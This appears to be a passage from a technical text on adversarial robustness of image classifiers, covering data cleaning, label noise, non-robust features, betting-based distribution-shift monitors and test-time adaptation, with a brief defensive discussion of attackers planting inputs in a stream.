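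In an early study, *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) scored each example by its learning stability, the share of passes through the data in which the model classified it correctly under attack. They then removed either the least stable examples or random ones, and retrained from scratch. When they removed the least stable images first, they could drop up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and lose less than one percentage point of robust accuracy. Random removal lowered robust accuracy quickly.

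On CIFAR-10, removing only the least stable images raised robust accuracy. Many of these images looked ambiguous, but they were not simply mislabelled. In ordinary training, the less stable half of the dataset gave a more accurate model than the more stable half, so which images to remove depends on how developers will train the model.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a larger network and measured the drawbacks of removing data. Its attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

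| Removed from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| The 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| The 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing the hardest images gained 1.6 points of robust accuracy but lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy started to fall when the researchers removed more than about 20% of the images. The benefit also depends on the attack. In a separate experiment with changes of at most 2 out of 255, removing the hardest tenth lowered robust accuracy from 83.0% to 82.7%.

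Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorisation. A model trained with the 5,000 hardest images classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack, compared with 0% for a model trained without them. What the first model learned about those images apparently could not be learned from the other 45,000.

Instead of deleting hard images, the researchers propose making their labels less certain. If d is an image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, the given class gets the probability

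1 − (1 − λ)d

and the other classes share the rest equally. With λ = 0.8, an image of medium difficulty (d = 0.5) has a target of 0.9 for its given class. In CIFAR-10, each of the other nine classes gets about 0.011. This raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0%, while clean accuracy barely changed (87.2% to 87.1%). Across four data sets and two forms of adversarial training, it gave higher robust accuracy under the stronger of two attacks than either removing the hardest tenth or softening every label equally. Softening is therefore a better first choice than deletion in adversarial training, at least for valid images.

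### How adversarial training creates label noise

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test data often peaks and then falls while accuracy on the training data keeps rising, which is called robust overfitting. In their 2021 experiments on learning stability, Dong and colleagues removed images from the CIFAR-10 training set, starting with the least stable. Robust overfitting disappeared after they removed about 30% of the images for one training method and 50% for the other.

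The same three researchers proposed an explanation in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2022). Suppose an attack alters photographs of stop signs so that the right label is "stop" with probability 0.9 and "give way" with probability 0.1. The training program still labels all of them "stop". If the labels followed the new probabilities, about one in ten would be "give way", so keeping the old label has the same effect as about 10% label noise. In their theory, the noise grows with the size of the change and with the ambiguity of the original images.

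To test this, they altered 5,000 images once and then trained a model on them in the ordinary way. The model clearly overfitted when the alterations were large. A model trained on images with heavy random noise did not, which suggests that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

Their remedy mixes the original label with the answer of a model that has already been through adversarial training:

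new label = λ × (the model's probabilities) + (1 − λ) × (the original label)

If the model gives an altered stop sign a 0.7 probability of being a stop sign and λ, the weight on the model's prediction, is 0.8, the new target is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. The method also rescales the model's confidence, and it sets λ and the amount of rescaling by minimising the loss on validation data. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training peaked at 47.4% robust accuracy and ended at 41.4%. With the new labels, it peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%, so the drop after the peak shrank from about 6 points to about 0.3.

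This is good evidence that softer labels reduce overfitting, but weaker evidence that the old labels were wrong, because a person would usually still recognise the altered sign as a stop sign. Dong and colleagues also had to estimate the supposedly true probabilities with a model. Checking labels by hand would not remove this kind of noise, because each label is right for the original photograph.

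### Properties of the data linked to robust accuracy

In *It Is All About Data* (2023), Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues searched more than 4,000 papers and found 77 on how training data affect robustness to adversarial examples. The table summarises the main links they report.

| Property | Link to robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | A robust model needs more examples than one that is only accurate |
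| Number of values in each input | Inputs with more values require more examples and tend to make models less robust |
| Density within a class | Dense classes go with higher robust accuracy, and adversarial examples are common in sparse regions |
| Distance between classes | A larger distance forces the attacker to make a larger change |
| Concentration (how fast the region of errors grows as inputs move) | If it is high, some vulnerability is unavoidable |
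| Wrong labels | They reduce robust accuracy |
| Detail of the labels | Splitting a broad class, such as "animal" into "cat" and "dog", may help |
| Fine and coarse detail in images | A wide range in the training set helps to prevent biases that attackers can exploit |

Most of the papers report experiments only on images and theory based on simple artificial distributions. They also usually cover one property at a time, although the properties interact. For example, shrinking photographs of signs reduces the number of values in each input but can also make two similar signs harder to tell apart.

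Given the link with density, a developer with money to collect more data has reason to fill sparse regions, such as rare signs at night, before adding more examples of common signs in daylight. Unrelated extra data can reduce robust accuracy, as it did in earlier experiments that Dong and colleagues cite. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the new examples also need labels from the new setting.

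### Vulnerability that comes from sound data

Cleaning can cure adversarial vulnerability only if faults in the data cause it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that much of it comes from patterns that really do predict the label. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f that averages zero over all the data. The feature is useful if E[y f(x)] > 0, where E is the average over the data. It is non-robust if that average becomes negative when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input:

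E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] < 0

A faint texture might usually occur on stop signs, for instance, and an attacker could erase it without anyone noticing.

To test whether such features are enough to learn from, the researchers built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Choose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, either at random or by a fixed rule.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary model assigns it to the target class.
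3. Give the altered image the target label. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new model on these images and test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

With random targets, the new model was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data and 10% for chance. The visible content might still have contained a little information about the target. The fixed rule guards against this. Under that rule, all the images labelled "cat" might look like dogs, so a model that relied on what people can see would label real dogs as cats. Accuracy with the fixed rule was still 43.7%, so the model must have learned useful patterns from changes that people hardly notice.

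This implies that a training set with no wrong labels, duplicates or damaged files can still produce a vulnerable model. Cleaning removes one source of error, but developers also need a training method that reduces the model's reliance on non-robust features. These features may also matter when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) links them to a set of unaltered test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones.

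Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, agree that attackers exploit such features but argue that this does not explain every adversarial example. Some attacks exploit blind spots specific to one trained model, which the researchers call adversarial bugs. To tell the two apart, they attacked one model and checked how much the answers changed in four others with the same design and training data but different random seeds. An attack that changes a predictive feature should also affect the other models. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, a sizeable share of the successful weak attacks exploited bugs, while stronger attacks mostly changed predictive features.

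The researchers also built adversarial examples that were meant to fool only one model. After random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, that model gave the right answer for 86% of them, compared with about 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. These single-model examples, or bugs, therefore seem much more fragile, though Crawford and colleagues expect most examples to fall between the two types.

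Crawford's team also tested a second data set from the 2019 work, in which Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained model uses. Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on these images gave a fairly robust model. When Crawford's team repeated this with changes of up to 8 out of 255, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

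The objection counts against the view that predictive features explain all adversarial vulnerability, but Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that there might be other causes. It also does not make cleaning the data a better remedy. A blind spot that appears with one random seed and not another is hard to attribute to a faulty training example, and filtering the images left the model almost as vulnerable as before. Adversarial training gave some protection against both kinds of attack.

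### Checking the model after a change

Removing any data changes the training distribution. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes removal as the counterpart of selection bias, because the model learns from a selected sample but must work on the original population. A developer who deletes confusing night photographs may therefore create the shift the analysis was meant to find. To detect this, the analyst should compare the old and new models on clean data and on each important kind of OOD data, such as foreign signs or snow.

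Measuring robust accuracy requires a strong attack, adapted to any defence the model uses. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 appeared to reduce robust accuracy from 56.4% to 56.2% under a standard attack, but a stronger attack revealed an increase from 51.8% to 52.6%.

Average scores can hide harm to rare groups. *RCAP* (2026) notes that leading methods for removing data during training can give high average accuracy but poor accuracy on harder classes and minority groups. If a rare sign makes up 0.1% of the test set and accuracy on it falls from 60% to zero, overall accuracy drops by only 0.06 percentage points. The analyst should report each important group separately and collect enough test examples to measure it. An accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when measured on 20 photographs of a sign, and about 2.4 when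 measured on 400.

The comparison of old and new models should also use several seeds and include models trained after removing the same number of examples at random, as in the earlier procedure for checking influence scores.

The final comparison needs a test set that played no part in choosing which data to change. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the training data, all of which give models that are truly 90% accurate, and measures each model on the same 1,000 photographs. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest-scoring version would appear about 1.8 points better than it is, on average. Using the same photographs makes the errors related, which usually reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. The team can avoid this by choosing between versions on validation data and using the test set only once, after the choice. If the result leads to another round of changes,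 that set becomes validation data and the team needs a new test set.

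## Monitoring and adapting to test data that arrive in a stream

Once the sign classifier is in use, the car's camera sends it a stream of new photographs, and the developers want to know soon after the photographs start to differ from the training data. They can monitor the stream and raise an alarm, or let the model adapt to the new photographs.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate of a two-sample test applies to a single use, and the risk of at least one false alarm grows with repeated testing. Even if nothing changes, an analyst who runs an independent test on each hour's photographs has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm after a day and 99.98% after a week. Applying the Bonferroni correction to a year of hourly tests would lower the threshold for each test to 0.05/8,760, or about 0.000006, so an hour's photographs would have to look extremely unusual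 to raise an alarm. A small change that lasts for months could go unnoticed, because each test uses only one hour's photographs.

Repeated testing also takes a lot of computing if each test compares the latest window of inputs with the whole reference set. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) avoids this by processing the reference set once. Its method finds confidence thresholds that a known share of ordinary inputs should pass, then checks whether too few inputs in the latest window pass them. This took about 100,000 times less computing than the best earlier method. An analyst can also run the batch tests for adversarial inputs over a sliding window. Faster tests do not solve the problem of false alarms, though, because each window tested could produce one.

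### Testing by betting

Testing by betting accumulates evidence over the whole stream and lets the analyst check it after every input. A hypothetical gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each input that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth after a bet equals the wealth before it. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one if nothing changes, however long it runs.

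To see why, suppose the gambler stops once their wealth reaches 20. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, and wealth is never negative. If the probability of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would push the expected wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible.

The gambler needs something to bet on whose distribution is known when there is no shift. A conformal p-value provides this. The monitor gives each photograph a score for how unusual it is, such as the model's uncertainty about its class. The p-value is the share of scores in a reference pool that are higher than the new one, counting the new score as part of the pool and breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely, so p is uniform between 0 and 1. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a simple bet that multiplies the wealth by

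1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. Choosing −1 is a bet on unusual photographs, and the factor becomes 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if p is uniform.

| Photograph | p | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.88 |

If p stayed at 0.05, the wealth would pass 20 after nine photographs. But while nothing changes, the typical wealth shrinks by about 4.4% per photograph, even though a few lucky runs keep the average at 1. After 100 ordinary photographs it is about 0.01, and it would then take 21 unusual photographs instead of nine to raise the alarm. Practical monitors therefore spread the wealth over several bets, including not betting at all, and move it towards those that have done better.

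### How new data contaminate the reference pool

A conformal test martingale monitors data by betting on conformal p-values. The standard version compares each new score with a reference pool, then adds the score to that pool. This keeps the p-values independent when the data distribution has not changed, but it weakens the evidence after a shift.

Suppose the pool starts with 100 daylight photographs, and the car's camera then records only night photographs, all with higher scores than any of the daylight ones. The first night photograph has a p-value below 0.01. After 100 night photographs, they make up half the pool, so the p-value averages about 0.25 and the betting factor is only 1.25. After 900, the p-value averages 0.45 and the night photographs look almost ordinary. Contamination is worst when the shift comes early, because the original pool is still small.

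The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same inputs is equally likely. Consecutive frames from one camera are not exchangeable because they are related. A monitor may correctly detect this relationship even when the mix of road conditions has not changed, so the analyst should keep one frame per sign or score each drive as a whole.

### Repairs with a fixed reference set

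In 2026, Shaer and colleagues proposed a monitor that compares every new score with the same reference set. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain how it works and where it is slow. A fixed set has a problem of its own: if its photographs happen to be unusually clear, ordinary photographs will keep looking unusual, and the gambler will get rich without any shift. The method therefore taxes each bet, and the factor becomes

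1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε), with ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Here η is the size and direction of the bet, κ is a scaling constant, n is the number of reference inputs and δ is the chance that the tax is too low. With δ = 5%, ε is 0.043 for 1,000 reference inputs and 0.30 for 20. The gambler can profit only if p differs from ½ by more than ε on average, and the difference can never exceed ½. With α and δ both at 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%. This bound is higher than α because the reference set may be unrepresentative by chance.

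The taxed monitor reacts slowly to late shifts because small bets lose wealth before the shift arrives. In simulations where the average score rose by one standard deviation, its median delay was 24 inputs when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 ordinary inputs.

Liu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among many gamblers, each of whom begins betting at a different point in the stream and holds cash until then. The gambler who starts just after the shift has therefore lost nothing before it. Later starters get smaller shares, and the one who starts at input 4,001 gets about 1/400,000 of the total. If each unusual photograph multiplies the wealth by 1.45, as in the earlier example, it takes about 35 more photographs to make up for that small share. A gambler who had bet at full size through all 4,000 ordinary photographs would typically need about 490 more to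 make up for the losses. Dividing the wealth makes the detection delay grow with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid growth of this order while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

They also tested the monitors on the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C. With 1,000 reference images, and damage that began after 8,000 clean images, their monitor took a median of 51 images to detect the change, compared with 245 for the taxed monitor it improves on. False-alarm rates stayed below 5%, except for the standard conformal monitor, whose rate reached 10% with 4,000 reference images. The main drawback is computing time, which grows slightly faster than the square of the number of inputs, so watching a stream for ten times as long takes more than 100 times as much computing.

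Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating exact odds for a fixed reference set. Three reference scores divide the scale into four gaps, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into each. If it falls into the top gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next score falls there with probability 2/5 and into each of the others with probability 1/5. In general, the probability of gap j at input t is

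(1 + N_j)/(n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier inputs in that gap. Bets at these odds are fair on average over all possible reference sets, which limits the overall false-alarm rate to 5%.

The next table shows how many images each monitor needed to detect the shift in 80% of runs when heavily damaged CIFAR-10 images arrived from the start of the stream.

| Monitor | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
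|---|---|---|---|
| Exact odds, betting on higher or lower scores | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Exact odds, also betting on the spread of scores | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Standard conformal monitor | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Fixed reference set with a tax | Not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The taxed monitor did badly because the tax is so high when the reference set is small. Betting on spread slows detection slightly here, but it addresses an important weakness of monitors that bet only on higher or lower scores. When Kuang and Xia made simulated scores more variable without moving their centre, those monitors detected almost none of the shifts within 1,000 inputs, while monitors that also bet on spread detected nearly all of them.

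A small reference set also limits what any monitor can detect, however long it runs, because new data add nothing to what the analyst knows about the old data. Consider normally distributed scores whose mean rises by a quarter of a standard deviation. With 20 reference scores, any method that keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5% for every possible distribution will detect this change at most 30% of the time. With 100 reference scores, the limit is 80%.

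### Ignoring mild shifts with WATCH

All these monitors also raise alarms for harmless changes. WATCH, a system from Prinster and colleagues, is designed to adapt to mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm only for shifts it cannot adapt to. It runs two conformal monitors. The first uses only the inputs, while the second needs labels because its scores measure the model's prediction error.

1. Both monitors start with equal weights on all the reference examples.
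2. If the input monitor passes a threshold, WATCH trains a domain classifier on old and new inputs to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become.
3. The error monitor then uses these estimates as weights when it calculates p-values.
4. If the error monitor still reaches its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

Suppose the reference set contains 90 day photographs with small errors and 10 night photographs with larger ones. A new night photograph with a typical night error has a p-value of about 0.05. If night scenes now make up half the stream, WATCH gives the 10 night photographs half the total weight, which raises that p-value to about 0.25. A typical day photograph then has a p-value of 0.75, so the average is 0.5 and the gambler makes no profit. If the model becomes worse on night photographs, their p-values fall again and the gambler's wealth grows.

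| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too large to adapt to |
| No change | Alarm | Outcome shift |

This diagnosis is rough. If the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, both monitors react and WATCH blames the covariate shift.

In a test on medical survey data, the population changed in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable. An ordinary conformal monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. With slightly brightened CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary monitor again raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted. WATCH raised an alarm only for the strongest change, when 70% of the images were damaged.

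After outcome shifts in three data sets, WATCH needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs to raise an alarm. A method that tracks prediction failures directly needed 537, 603 and 803 with the same 1% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Ordinary conformal monitors were as fast as WATCH, so its weighting does not explain the advantage. Conformal monitors react to any change in the distribution of errors, whereas the slower method raises an alarm only when there is evidence that failures have become more common. A weaker guarantee, which allows false alarms but keeps them at least 20,000 inputs apart on average, cut WATCH's delays to 102, 156 and 143.

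Early versions of the paper omitted a condition from the main proof. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added the missing condition, that a shift may depend on which inputs came before but not on their order. They report that the correction does not affect the experiments. The guarantee also requires the estimated weights to be correct, so an alarm may mean only that the domain classifier estimated them badly.

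### Tracking the model's errors

If correct labels arrive soon after each decision, the monitor can bet directly on the errors. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, set a tolerated error rate r and update the wealth after each label:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(z − r))

Here z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the bet. With r = 10% and λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the error rate rises to 30%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 labels. A rise to 15% is much harder to detect, because a bet with λ = 2 would lose money and even the best constant bet would take about 245 labels to reach 20.

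This method makes no assumption about the kind of shift and ignores changes that do no harm. But a car rarely learns the right label for a sign it has passed, and people can check only a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

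error on unlabelled inputs, by the second model's labels + (true error on labelled inputs − error on the same inputs by the second model's labels)

Suppose the error rate on the unlabelled photographs is 12% when measured against the second model's labels. On the labelled photographs, it is 14% against the second model's labels and 20% against the true labels. The estimated error rate is then 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%. An inaccurate second model makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the labelled photographs correct for the model's mistakes on average. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower limit on the average error so far exceeds an upper limit on the original error by more than a tolerance.

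Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. On increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images, the true average error exceeded the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for one that used only the labelled inputs. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. For a language model answering questions, the error exceeded the permitted level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one that used only labelled inputs did so at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with a better second model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small open model.

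These savings are modest, and the main settings allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, far more than the usual 5%. In a separate check with a target of 15%, the false alarm rate stayed below that level. Averaging over the whole stream causes some of the delay. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 25%, the average does not pass 10% until 333 steps later, even with perfect measurement. A bet on recent errors would react sooner to a sudden failure.

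### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

Test-time adaptation updates the model while it is in use instead of waiting for an alarm. The best-known approach, introduced in 2021 as TENT, minimises the entropy of the model's own predictions:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

For each batch, the method computes the average entropy of the model's predictions and takes a gradient step to lower it. The step usually changes only the parameters that scale and shift features in the network's normalisation layers. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.33, so each step makes the model more confident in the class that already has the highest probability.

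If most of the model's top predictions are right, the update to the shared parameters also helps with other images affected by the same fog or blur, but if they are wrong, it reinforces the model's mistakes. Entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases, since a model that labels every photograph "stop" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero. Researchers call a drift towards predicting only a few classes "model collapse".

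Correlated inputs increase the risk. Many methods estimate the mean and spread of the features from the current batch, and if the batch contains 64 frames of one stop sign, these numbers describe the sign more than the weather. Correlation also makes the gradient less reliable. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, derive the effective size of a batch of B inputs:

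B_eff = B / (1 + 4√ρ/(1 − √ρ))

Here ρ is between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the dependence between inputs fades with the distance between them. With ρ = 0.25, a batch of 64 is equivalent to about 13 independent inputs, and with ρ = 0.81, to fewer than two. The formula comes from an upper bound on the noise, so the actual reduction in effective batch size may be smaller.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptation methods that receive one image at a time. It tests them on 15 kinds of heavy damage from ImageNet-C, using a network that normalises each image separately. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, with the classes either shuffled or arriving in blocks. In the first two columns the model was reset before each kind of damage, while in the last two it kept adapting.

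| Method | Restored, shuffled | Restored, blocks | Continuous, shuffled | Continuous, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA (skips uncertain inputs) | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR (also seeks stable updates) | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 46.3% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| OriTTA (the new method) | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | About 42% |

Adapting for a long time without a reset did more damage than class order. Grouping the test data into blocks by class hurt EATA badly but hardly affected TENT on this network. On CIFAR-100, with a network that uses batch normalisation, the blocks lowered TENT's accuracy from 25.8% to 18.2% even with regular resets. The harm from correlated classes therefore depends on both the method and the network.

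### Single-input updates and resets

OriTTA sets a fixed target for each class before the stream begins, instead of minimising entropy. It generates one artificial image per class that the original model classifies with high confidence, then uses these images and the model's fixed final layer to calculate where each class's features should lie. During use, it updates the model only on inputs whose features are close to the target for their predicted class. It also keeps one image per class in memory and regularly pulls their features back towards the targets, so the model does not forget classes missing from the current block. If the updated model assigns more than a quarter of the remembered images to one class, OriTTA restores the original model.

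Hwang and colleagues repeated the fog test 100 times with shuffled classes and defined collapse as an accuracy below 5%. TENT collapsed in every run, DeYO and SaTeen (two recent entropy-based methods) in 66% and 62% of runs, and ReCAP in 33%. OriTTA, EATA and SAR never collapsed, though with 100 runs their true collapse rates could still be as high as about 3%. On three kinds of image noise, OriTTA was two or three percentage points less accurate than the best competing method when the model started fresh.

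Resets can prevent adaptation methods from collapsing, but a full reset also discards useful learning. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model only when its predictions are more concentrated on a few classes than their recent average. The further the concentration exceeds that average, the more layers they reset, starting from the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. They also pull parameters that mattered for earlier conditions back towards their past values.

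They tested it on long streams in which one kind of image damage gradually replaces another. ETA is an entropy-based method with no protection against collapse, and ROID continually blends the adapted model with the original.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA, no resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA, full resets at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
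| ETA, adaptive partial resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID, full resets at fixed intervals | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID, adaptive partial resets | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Adaptive resets help most on the hardest streams, although 22% accuracy is still useless for most purposes. A block of stop signs also concentrates the predictions, so it can trigger an unnecessary reset. On another set of damaged images, correlated labels lowered the accuracy of ROID with adaptive resets only from 49.5% to 49.1%. Lim and colleagues also found in one experiment that extra resets improved accuracy, apparently because they interrupted biased updates.

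The order of inputs can even be useful. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, leave the model's parameters alone and learn how often each class follows another. Suppose the model gives the current frame a 45% probability of being a stop sign and 55% of being a give-way sign, after a frame that was 90% likely to be a stop sign. If the sign stays the same between frames 90% of the time, the expected probability of "stop" before seeing the new frame is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Combining the two gives

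0.45 × 0.82 / (0.45 × 0.82 + 0.55 × 0.18) = 79%

The method raised the accuracy of unadapted models by an average of 1.5 percentage points across image, sensor and text data. When the order of the test data carries no information, the method uses the model's own prediction.

### Attackers who plant inputs

Bar-Shalom and colleagues name an attack as one possible cause of a shift and include adversarial examples in their tests. An attacker can also choose how many inputs to plant in a stream and when to send them, which those tests don't allow for.

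An attacker can use dilution to delay detection by betting, just as with batch tests. If 5% of the photographs are planted and each has a p-value of 0.02, the best constant bet takes roughly 900 photographs to reach a wealth of 20, by which time about 45 planted ones have passed. An attacker could also balance very high scores with very low ones, and a monitor that bets only on the direction of the change would miss this. A run of strange images is enough to raise a false alarm deliberately, because the 5% guarantee covers only false alarms that occur by chance.

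Adaptation is more vulnerable to attack, because each accepted input changes how the model treats later ones. When a method normalises by batch, planted images can also immediately affect other images in the same batch. Adapting only to inputs that the model classifies with high confidence offers little protection, since an attacker can make an image that the model confidently misclassifies. The adaptation experiments above used damaged images and unusual class orders, not planted inputs, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well the methods would resist such an attack.

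### Fixed sets and streams compared

| | Analysis of a fixed set | Monitoring | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | A complete test set and a reference set; labels to measure lost accuracy | A reference set and new inputs as they arrive; labels to track errors | The model and unlabelled inputs |
| Speed | Starts after collection ends, and may require retraining | About 20 inputs to several hundred in the tests above | Updates after each input or batch |
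| Guarantee | A false-alarm rate for one planned test | A limit on ever raising a false alarm, if the assumptions hold | Usually none, and accuracy can fall close to zero |
| Ability to explain a failure | Can find the affected inputs, split the loss and test causes by retraining | Gives the time of the alarm and sometimes the rough kind of shift | Low, and updates can erase evidence |
| Exposure to attack | An attacker must place inputs in the set, but cannot react to each result | An attacker can dilute an attack or cause false alarms | Planted inputs can change answers to other inputs |

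Teams can combine monitoring, adaptation and error tracing, but adapting the model makes the other two harder. The model's scores change even if the inputs do not, so the monitor should use a frozen copy of the original model. Tracing an error later requires the parameters the model had when it made the error, so the team should save the parameters regularly, along with the recent inputs.

### When an alarm should start the fuller analysis

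An alarm from an error monitor is enough to start the full analysis, because it is direct evidence that the model has become less accurate than the team allows. The team should first pause adaptation and save the inputs from before and after the alarm. It should then check the data pipeline before looking for a change in the world.

When an input monitor raises an alarm, the team should first check quickly whether the change is harmless. They could label 200 randomly chosen recent inputs, which would measure a 10% error rate to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the error rate is clearly above the permitted level, or much higher in an important group such as night scenes, the team should begin the full analysis. If the error rate is acceptable, they can add the new conditions to the reference set and restart the monitor. For rare failures with serious consequences, such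 as missed stop signs, 200 random inputs are too few, so the team should also label the inputs that the detectors rank as most unusual.

Repeated resets of an adapting model should trigger the same check, even if no monitor has raised an alarm. A gradual rise in disagreement between the adapted model and its frozen copy should also trigger it, because either model may be wrong.

To confirm a shift with a two-sample test, the analyst should use inputs that arrived after the alarm. The earlier inputs caused the alarm because they looked unusual, so testing them again would make even a false alarm look convincing.
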